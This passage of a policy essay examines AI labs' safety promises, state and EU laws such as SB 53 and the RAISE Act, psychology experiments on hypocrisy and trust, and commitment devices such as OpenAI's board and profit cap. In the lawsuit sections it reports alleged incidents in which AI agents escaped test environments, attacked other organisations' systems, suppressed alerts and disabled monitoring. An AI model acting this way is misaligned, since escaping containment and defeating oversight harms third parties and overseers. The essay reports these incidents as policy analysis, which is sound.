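| OpenAI | License or register the most capable models (2023) | Keep general-purpose models out of the EU's high-risk class (2022); leave safety to federal government (2024); voluntary federal scheme with relief from state laws (2025) | The 2022 request, not clearly; the later ones together, yes |
| Google | AI needs regulation, in proportion to the risk (2020) | Put the EU's strictest duties on companies that choose high-risk uses; reject SB 1047; override state rules | Mostly not, because the public position was so general |
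| Anthropic | Governments should require transparency and testing | Remove most enforcement before harm from SB 1047; pass SB 53 | Partly, on SB 1047 |
| Meta | Open models make AI safer and more widely available | Reject SB 1047 | No |

Meta also refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025 and said that Europe was heading down the wrong path. It was openly hostile to regulation, so lawmakers were less likely to misjudge it. Critics have more statements to hold against a company that has praised regulation for years, but that doesn't make it worse than a company that never praised it.

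Political spending is harder to fake than a speech because it costs money. Much of it has gone through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. In August 2025, Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch one called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose what it considers a patchwork of state AI laws. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is not direct evidence of OpenAI's policy. Meta started its own super PACs to support state politicians friendly to AI, and by early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

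Anthropic's spending is consistent with its public position, but that does not establish its motives. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of scaring people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei denied this and pointed out that SB 53 spares smaller companies. The law does put lighter requirements on developers with annual revenue below $500 million. It could still benefit Anthropic by requiring its largest rivals to do something Anthropic already did, and Anthropic could also believe that the law was good policy.

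### How regulators come to rely on promises

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, afterward praised Altman for his "actual actions" as well as his "words and rhetoric". Altman had mostly offered words, because the licensing agency he had proposed did not exist. Two months later, OpenAI and other labs made their first voluntary commitments to the White House.

Regulators who rely on such promises may postpone making rules. If a legislator thinks labs have already agreed to pause when their safeguards fall behind, writing a pause into law seems less necessary. This sets up the time inconsistency problem.

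Lawmakers also base laws on companies' own documents, as California did with SB 53. From February 2025, Karnofsky was pushing inside Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, while the legislature was writing a law that would require companies to follow frameworks like Anthropic's. There is no sign that legislators knew about this argument. It might have mattered to them, because it was partly about whether such frameworks could work at all. Had they known, they could have set a minimum standard of their own.

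Officials can ask for private evidence, but they often begin without it. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, as Florida's Attorney General announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In the complaint, the Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". This is normal legal wording, but it also describes the position of most regulators, who have a company's public promises and must infer what happened in private. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

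Regulators' impressions of a lab's executives can partly substitute for information they lack. In September 2025, Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was encouraged by OpenAI's response to reports of harm to children but also wanted changes such as age checks. Fourteen months later, he sued the company over a different safety problem. He may have been right both times, but a regulator can learn little about how engineers are monitoring one problem from an executive's sincerity about another.

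### What SB 53 reaches

The Attorney General enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers that materially change their frameworks must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu notes that a company can meet this duty by explaining the general reasons for a revision, without listing what it changed.

The law also bans every developer it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that this means the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A false account of how much computing power a safety team received would probably fall outside the ban unless the framework covered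 it, and so would most statements about openness or profit.

Legislators weakened this part before passing the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption makes a company's reasons relevant, because the company can defend a false statement by showing that it honestly and reasonably believed the statement was true. Internal emails could support or undermine that defense.

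According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law also protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The OpenAI researchers dismissed in October 2026 were in a dispute about contact with METR, so the law would not obviously have protected them for that contact.

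Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The state can therefore learn things that published frameworks leave out. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reports that the law exempts these summaries and companies' incident reports from public records requests. The exemption is sensible for security, but it leaves outsiders relying on officials to notice discrepancies between the summaries and the published frameworks.

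An early dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required safeguards at that level against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

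OpenAI replied that it had to add those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

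Even if OpenAI interpreted the rule correctly, it explained the rule in the same document in which it reported that the model had passed, so an outsider could not have known beforehand what the framework required. OpenAI also says it has no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relies on indirect tests. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

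### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The state can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators first passed would also have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer had promised. Hochul and the legislature removed that rule in negotiations.

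The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. Providers can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, but it must still obey the Act.

Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Zhu adds that they must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, although one vague line can cover several changes. The AI Office can compare the full texts itself, but the public may see only a summary.

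Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict the sale of those models, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information. Officials can therefore check a lab's conduct directly, and they could request internal risk assessments, which may contain some of the lab's reasoning. However, a provider's obligations do not depend on its motives.

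### Deception and securities law

Older laws apply to some of these promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. State consumer laws work similarly. It is hard to show that a safety framework affected consumers' choices, since few people read one before subscribing to a chatbot.

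Securities law protects investors, including those in private companies, and it can apply to the reasons people give for a decision. The main precedent is *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case. A bank's directors recommended a merger to minority shareholders and told them that $42 a share was a high and fair price. Doris Sandberg, one of the shareholders, said the directors did not believe this but backed the merger to keep their board seats.

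The Court held that a statement of reasons can be a false statement of fact, because directors either act for the reasons they give or they don't, and company records can show which. It added that a hidden motive is not enough by itself, and that the statement must also mislead people about its subject, here the value of the shares. Sandberg still lost, because the merger did not need the minority's votes, so the false statement had not caused it.

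If a lab tells investors that it is delaying a model for safety reasons when the real reason is that customers do not want it, investors who relied on this might have a claim, since the false reason would hide a commercial problem. Investors would have a much weaker claim if the lab told them it published its research to benefit humanity but really did so to attract recruits, unless the difference affected the value of their shares. Recruits, users and people exposed to the technology's risks cannot sue under securities law unless they bought or sold shares.

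| Law | Words | Conduct | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Bans false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Requires a large developer to follow its own framework | Requires a published justification for changes; good faith can be a defence |
| RAISE Act | Penalises false statements | Requires safety protocols and incident reports | Little |
| EU AI Act and Code | Penalises misleading information given to the Commission | Yes, through evaluations and restrictions | Requires stated reasons for changes; officials can ask for internal assessments |
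| Consumer deception law | Yes, if likely to mislead consumers | Mainly as evidence that the words were false | Usually unnecessary |
| Securities law | Yes, statements to investors | Mainly as evidence that the words were false | Yes, if a false reason also misled investors about something important |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger a community.

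The state alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

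The state's complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI could have told investigators about every incident, however minor, and published only the serious ones. Whether it misled the public depends on how it described the published list.

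SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents to the state, let alone to the public. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or injury. Some incidents could still fall under another category, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. This may be partly why Bonta turned to older, broader laws.

OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has added since July. This is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI hid the attack, but a weaker one to the claim about its earlier assurances, because a company can be very open after an accident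 and still have exaggerated its precautions beforehand.

The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to release internal records from the weeks before the attack. These might show whether the people who wrote the assurances knew about the warning signs, and so whether they were careless or dishonest. Bonta may not need to show dishonesty, since California's law covers business practices likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally.

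The fines could be trivial. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted one for every user the statements reached. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would probably matter more than the fines.

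### Would companies promise less?

If the law punishes companies for breaking promises but does not require them to make any, the safest course is to promise very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Privacy law offers a precedent. For years, the FTC mainly enforced whatever American companies had written in their privacy policies, and many companies responded with long documents that permitted almost anything. The agency could still win large cases, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over breaches of an earlier privacy order. But the threat of penalties did not make the average privacy policy stricter.

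Being open about safety problems can carry a similar risk. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other labs may conclude that publishing such findings gives evidence to people who might sue them.

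So far there is little sign that SB 53 has made frameworks weaker. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments in the revisions for which labs published an account. Of the changes made before the law took effect, 78% weakened the commitment, compared with 72% of those made afterwards. This compares only three earlier revisions with five later ones, and labs may have started preparing for the law before it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had started pushing for that before legislators finished writing it.

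Companies can also separate their legal duties from their ambitions, as Anthropic did when it moved its security audit commitments into a separate compliance framework. This could strengthen a commitment by giving it legal force. But it also makes changes harder to follow, especially since Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the website where it publishes the framework.

If a lab promises less, recruits, customers and governments may prefer a rival with firmer commitments. If penalties for breaking promises make them more believable, a careful lab gains more by making them. These incentives only work if those audiences notice the difference, which the coding studies suggest is difficult.

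Legislators can reduce the problem by setting different rules for different kinds of failure. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects a company that honestly but wrongly believed it was complying. Zhu proposes requiring labs to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A lab could still abandon a bad rule under this proposal, but it would have to disclose the change.

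Neither measure helps with a lab that promises almost nothing from the start. To cover such a lab, the law has to set requirements that do not depend on what the company has written, as EU law does.

### Brussels and Washington in December 2026

The Commission may soon test those powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU could have little power over the experiments in which the agents escaped, even though it could regulate the models the companies sell.

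*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that were pending in Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
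- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of it would take effect after 18 months.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would give officials the best view of conduct, and perhaps of the discussions behind it, depending on what its evaluators could read. The MONITOR Act is the closest to the licensing system that Altman recommended in 2023. The bill contains much of what he asked for, so OpenAI's lobbying on it would be a fairer test of that recommendation than the 2022 paper.

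## Experiments and surveys: what a discovered gap does to trust

A lab that wants to drop a promise has to guess how much trust it would lose by announcing the change, and how much more it might lose if someone else found out. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested parts of this question, mostly with invented people and companies. Nearly all their evidence is about the general public, with much less about researchers choosing an employer, or governments and rival labs deciding whether to rely on a promise.

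### Why people dislike hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites give a false impression of how they behave. In the first of five studies, 619 people read about characters who discussed wrongdoing such as doping or cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In another study, condemning a behavior improved a character's reputation more than simply saying they did not do it.

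The third study compared characters who all did the same thing, such as downloading music illegally. On a sliding scale, the 451 participants rated characters who had said nothing about it 45 on average, those who had lied about doing it 36, and those who had condemned it 32. A later replication with 338 people found similar penalties for lying and hypocrisy, but no clear difference between them. The replication was probably too small to detect a difference as modest as the original one.

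The study most relevant to AI labs introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. But characters got no credit for confessing to a different but equally serious wrong, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

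If people judge labs in the same way, a lab that backs away from a commitment without announcing it cannot make up for that by admitting to something else. For example, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests were late, but that would do little to placate someone who later discovered the wider exception to its pause commitment.

### Promises with exceptions

If a lab admits from the start that it won't always keep to its rules, the admission may backfire. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared people who said it is never okay to lie with people who said it sometimes is, across six studies with 3,545 participants. Both groups then told equivalent lies. Participants judged the flexible speakers more harshly, even though only the absolutists had contradicted themselves.

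The difference in moral judgement ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations across the five studies that measured it. (Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Flexible speakers also did worse than people who took no position on lying. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert adds that even participants who thought lying was sometimes acceptable preferred the absolutists. They took an absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, and catching the speaker in a lie only slightly weakened that belief.

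This gives labs an unfortunate incentive to play down the exceptions to their commitments. A lab that prominently says it will pause unless its rivals carry on may lose trust immediately, while one that promises to pause and puts the exception in a footnote may lose less, even after it uses the exception. The finding may not apply fully to escape clauses, though, because "it is sometimes okay to lie" gives no conditions. An escape clause can specify exactly when it applies and who decides, which people might find more reassuring.

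The two sets of findings are compatible because an honest hypocrite still believes in the standard and admits falling short of it, whereas Huppert's flexible speakers held a lower standard. A lab that said "we should have paused, and we didn't" would be like the honest hypocrite. When Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, it said instead that it no longer thought a company should promise to pause alone. That is closer to the flexible position, so its candour may have earned it less forgiveness than the research on honest hypocrites suggests.

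Companies can also do more than they advertise. Ginder tested several combinations of corporate words and actions on 559 American consumers. Participants saw companies as more committed and sincere if their words matched their actions, or if they were "discreet" about their good work. A lab could take this as advice to promise little and do safety work quietly, but then outsiders would have few public promises to hold it to.

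### Companies that contradict themselves

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that consumers thought a company more hypocritical when its statement about social responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it than when it came after. Consumers can take a later statement as a resolution to do better. Labs usually make their promises first, which is the order consumers found more hypocritical.

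Another experiment compared failing at a goal with working against it. Its 450 participants, nearly all British, saw charts in which a company reported progress on its environmental and social goals. Some then read that a magazine had found no progress, and others read that the company had spent over $3 million lobbying against carbon rules. Both reports made the company seem more hypocritical, and the researchers found no significant difference between their effects.

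That result is discouraging for anyone who wants the public to distinguish a sincere promise that failed from an insincere one, but the evidence is mixed. In *Effect of Matching Between the Adopted Corporate Response Strategy and the Type*, an experiment on responses to corporate hypocrisy, participants perceived moral failings more in one case than in another. They also saw a wider gap between the company's words and deeds when they thought it had moral problems (an average score of 5.7, compared with 4.9). People who already think badly of a lab may therefore see a larger contradiction in the same facts.

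A good reputation gave little protection. In the British experiment, the conflicting reports raised perceived hypocrisy by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale for Clorox, which had a very good reputation, but by only 0.5 to 0.6 for Monsanto, which had a very bad one and so had less to lose. Similarly, Dong et al. (2021) found that people judged individual hypocrites more severely if they seemed competent, because the contradiction then looked more deliberate and self-interested. A lab known for both caution and technical skill could be judged especially harshly for contradicting its commitments.

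### An insurer that lied about AI

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested false claims about the use of AI. Its 401 American participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL, which said either that it used AI or that it did not. They then imagined falling ill and receiving less cover than they expected, and learned whether PWXL had used AI to calculate it. About 100 people saw each version. The table shows their average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

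| What PWXL said and did | Attitude to PWXL | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

The researchers compared each dishonest company with the honest one that had made the same claim. Falsely denying using AI made attitudes toward the company worse by 0.97 standard deviations and reduced the likelihood of renewing by 0.78, both large effects. Falsely boasting about AI made no significant difference to either.

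These comparisons vary what the company did as well as whether it lied. Attitudes were 1.27 points lower towards the company that falsely denied using AI than towards the one that truthfully denied it. But attitudes were also 0.90 points lower towards the honest company that used AI than towards the honest one that did not. Among the companies that used AI, lying about it lowered attitudes by only another 0.37 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and hardly changed the likelihood of renewing.

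Of the two companies that didn't use AI, the one that boasted of using it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. This could be a penalty for lying, or participants may have disliked hearing about AI in their health cover. The second explanation fits the whole table quite well, since only the company with no connection to AI scored much higher than the rest.

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) argues by analogy with greenwashing (false environmental claims) that exaggerating the use of AI brings short-term gains but erodes trust if people discover it. The PWXL experiment is consistent with some loss of trust but cannot show how much of that loss came from the deception.

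### Admitting a change or having it exposed

One experiment came close to comparing admission with exposure. Researchers asked 338 students at an American university to consider two versions of a fictitious company, Nova. In one, Nova reported that its social and environmental record had improved, but a news organisation reported that the record had got worse. In the other, both reported the decline. The students leaned towards the honest Nova, averaging 5.01 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Many explained that at least the company wasn't lying.

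The students saw both versions side by side, which probably drew their attention to honesty, whereas real audiences see only one version. Nova also hadn't broken a promise, so the experiment is about admitting bad results rather than abandoning a commitment.

Explaining a change of position seems to make it look less hypocritical. In an experiment described by Kellogg Insight, participants read about a man who opposed capital punishment and then voted for it. They thought him less hypocritical if they also read that he had happened to hear speakers make a moral case for it before the vote. But the story's narrator gave this explanation, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A lab has to explain its own change of mind, and its critics can reasonably ask whether it is giving its real reasons.

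How people judge a reversal also depends on the reasons first given for the position. SPSP notes that if two people support immigration and later vote to restrict it, most people see more hypocrisy in the one who had called supporting it morally right than in the one who had called it practical. Meta and OpenAI both became less open, but Meta had been frank about its commercial reasons for openness, while OpenAI's founders had written about creating value for everyone. On this evidence, OpenAI's retreat should look more hypocritical, even to people who think the two companies ended up about equally closed.

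Expressions of regret have more limited effects. In *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, about 250 people read a story about a chairman who had acted hypocritically. When the story presented the episode as one of redemption, 28% of those who read nothing about his feelings expected him not to repeat the decision, compared with 62% of those who read that he felt guilty and 81% of those who read that he felt ashamed. When the story presented the episode as part of a recurring pattern, no more than 10% of any group expected him to change. If a lab has already apologised for one silent revision, a second apology is unlikely to help much.

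Together, the experiments suggest that if outsiders are going to discover a gap anyway, a lab will probably lose less trust by admitting to that specific gap first, especially if it still accepts the standard it failed to meet. They do not show that a lab loses less trust by admitting a gap than by staying silent about one that is never discovered, and Huppert's results suggest that admission can lead to a greater loss.

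How far these results apply to AI labs is also uncertain, since none appeared in the experiments. Participants read about the statement and the contrary conduct within a few minutes of each other, whereas years may pass between a lab's promise and its retreat, and few members of the public have read a safety framework. When a lab announces that it is dropping a little-known promise, most people learn of the promise for the first time. The lab could lose more trust by announcing the change than an experiment would predict, because few people would otherwise have noticed.

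The few people who have read the promise may react much more strongly than people in an experiment, because some of them made decisions based on it. But sympathisers can be forgiving. In two studies of climate advocacy with 962 participants, strong supporters of climate policy penalised hypocrisy less than others, and people were more lenient towards hypocrites who shared their politics. The people most interested in AI safety include both Anthropic's natural allies and some of the angriest critics of its 2026 revision, so their reactions are hard to predict from these studies.

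Researchers could directly test how a discovered gap affects trust by randomly assigning people to read that a lab had kept a promise, openly revised it, or silently revised it before a journalist found out. About 175 people per version would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. They could add a fourth group who read only the original promise, to cover the case in which nobody finds out.

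### What a poll could show

Opinion polls measure how much people trust AI companies, but a low figure does not show that broken promises caused the distrust. In the PWXL experiment, the insurer's average score was 3.39, below the midpoint of the scale, even when it told the truth and used no AI. Participants' attitude to the insurance industry in general averaged only 3.01. A poll about PWXL would therefore find low trust whether or not the company had lied.

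People can distrust AI companies because they fear for their jobs, worry about privacy or dislike large companies. A survey question about whether they "trust AI companies" would also combine different kinds of trust, since someone could trust a lab to build a reliable chatbot but not to put safety ahead of profit.

Asking the same survey question before and after a broken promise would help measure the effect on trust, but other events in the same period could also change the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and gave $20 million to a political group. If trust in the company had fallen that month, the cause could have been either event or something else.

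A comparison with other labs would remove some of these influences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in Anthropic fell from 40% to 34% while trust in its rivals fell from 38% to 35%. The general decline would account for three of the six points Anthropic lost, and the other three would be specific to Anthropic. The donation could still explain those three points, rather than the dropped commitment. A randomised survey in which only half the respondents read about the dropped commitment would isolate its effect much better. But it would measure how people react when told about the change, not how much trust the company actually lost among people who mostly never heard of it.

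### Recruits and staff

Some experimental evidence suggests that hypocrisy puts off potential recruits. In one experiment, 156 British adults read a fictitious manufacturer's environmental goals, and about half also read that it had spent money to block action on climate change. The researchers estimated that the resulting impression of hypocrisy lowered people's interest in working there by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. But people give up nothing by saying they wouldn't apply to an imaginary manufacturer, while an AI researcher who turns down a lab may give up a very large salary and the chance to work on the best models.

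The evidence from actual labs is mostly individual stories. Jan Leike left OpenAI after complaining that his team was short of computing power, and at least one critic of Anthropic's 2026 revision said people had made career decisions based on the earlier policy. These accounts make it plausible that broken promises lead some people to leave or stay away, but they do not show how many. People who leave over a broken promise also have more reason to explain themselves publicly than people who leave for better pay.

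The departures from OpenAI's superalignment team also show how hard it is to isolate one cause. Members could have left because of the shortage of computing power, the turmoil over Altman's firing or better opportunities at rival labs. To measure the effect of a broken promise, one would want to count the safety researchers who applied, declined offers and resigned in the months before and after the lab broke it, and compare those counts with figures for other teams and other labs. Labs could compile most of these figures from their own personnel records.

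Departures can also be a poor measure of trust among those who remain. Some staff who have lost confidence in the lab may stay because they think they can do more good inside it, or because leaving would be expensive.

### Governments and rival labs

Officials may be less impressed by absolute promises than the public is, because they are tempted to make such promises themselves. Huppert and colleagues surveyed local government officials across the United States, who expected constituents to trust them more if they condemned all lying and then lied than if they admitted that lying was sometimes acceptable. This shows that the officials understood the incentive, but not whether they would recognize when a company was responding to it.

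Governments can also act on distrust in ways that consumers cannot, such as issuing subpoenas or passing laws. California's suit against OpenAI is an example, but one case can't show how much a broken promise changes a government's willingness to accept the next promise.

For rival labs, even a small loss of trust could matter a great deal. In Farrell and Rabin's hunting game, a hunter gets 9 or nothing for hunting stag, depending on whether the other hunter does the same, and 8 or 7 for hunting rabbits. If p is the probability that the other hunter keeps a promise to hunt stag, she should join in only if:

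9p > 8p + 7(1 − p)

So p must be above 7/8, or 87.5%. A hunter who was 90% confident in her partner would hunt stag, but at 85% she would hunt rabbits. Real labs don't know their payoffs this precisely, but if holding back alone would leave a lab much worse off, trusting its rivals slightly less might make it stop holding back altogether. By contrast, an insurance customer who trusts a company slightly less will probably renew anyway.

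## Commitment devices: which arrangements have held

Labs that need to trust each other that much need commitment devices, which make a promise costly or impossible to break. AI labs have tried several, such as putting a nonprofit in charge, capping investors' profits and letting independent trustees choose directors. Five questions help in judging any of them:

- What triggers it?
- Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
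- Who can enforce it?
- What does a breach cost?
- Who can amend it?

The last question is easy to overlook. A lab that can rewrite a rule whenever it likes never has to break it.

### The board's power to fire Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. In June 2023, Altman presented this as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). On paper this was a strong commitment device, because the directors could fire him whenever they lost confidence in him, without anyone's permission.

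OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and nearly all the employees threatened to go. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," said the philosopher Toby Ord. The directors had kept the legal power to remove Altman, but using it would have wrecked the company.

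People still disagree about whether the directors were right to fire him, but the staff and Microsoft could have reversed a justified dismissal in the same way.

OpenAI's executives had earlier dropped their idea of playing countries off against one another after several employees talked about quitting, according to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes. The threat of losing staff can therefore enforce caution or defeat it, depending on what the staff want. In 2023 many of them were also about to sell shares, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman.

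### The profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Checking whether an investor had reached the cap required arithmetic rather than judgment.

The cap was weak because OpenAI and its investors could agree to remove it. They did so in October 2025, before the company had any profits to cap. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026.

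Mowshowitz argues that investors got the uncapped profits in exchange for nothing. In the deal's defence, OpenAI needed far more capital than anyone foresaw in 2019, and Delaware's attorney general hired a financial adviser to examine the terms. Whether the nonprofit lost out depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If profits are moderate, the nonprofit's quarter of them may be worth more than what it would have received after investors reached their caps. If AI makes the company extraordinarily wealthy, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit most of that wealth. The founders created the cap for this second case, and gave it up as that case began to look more plausible.

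### Merge and assist

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, and the charter names no outside enforcer and no penalty for breaking the promise.

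According to Tech Brew, Amodei's top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated its 2019 investment from Microsoft was to preserve this clause. In the New Yorker's account, Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied it existed. Amodei then read it aloud to him and had a colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters he did not remember this.

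The contract would show whether the provision existed, so this dispute should be easier to settle than most arguments about what people said in meetings. But Amodei's complaint that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" seems too strong. The charter requires OpenAI to stop competing and to assist, and although a veto on a merger would have removed the most complete way of keeping that promise, OpenAI could still have done both.

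Nobody has tested the clause. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker suggested that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to consider joining forces with others. By September 2026, Karpf was describing Anthropic as the current winner of the race, and Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company. OpenAI has kept competing. It may believe that no rival is close enough to AGI or shares its values, but nobody outside the company can make it explain its decision.

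OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a much more enforceable clause, which said that if OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Either company could have gone to court over it, since both had lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. But the parties to a contract can also agree to drop a clause, and this one appeared to end on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The public had no say, although OpenAI had presented the clause as a protection for its mission.

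### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes. OpenAI then accepted conditions in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025):

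- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
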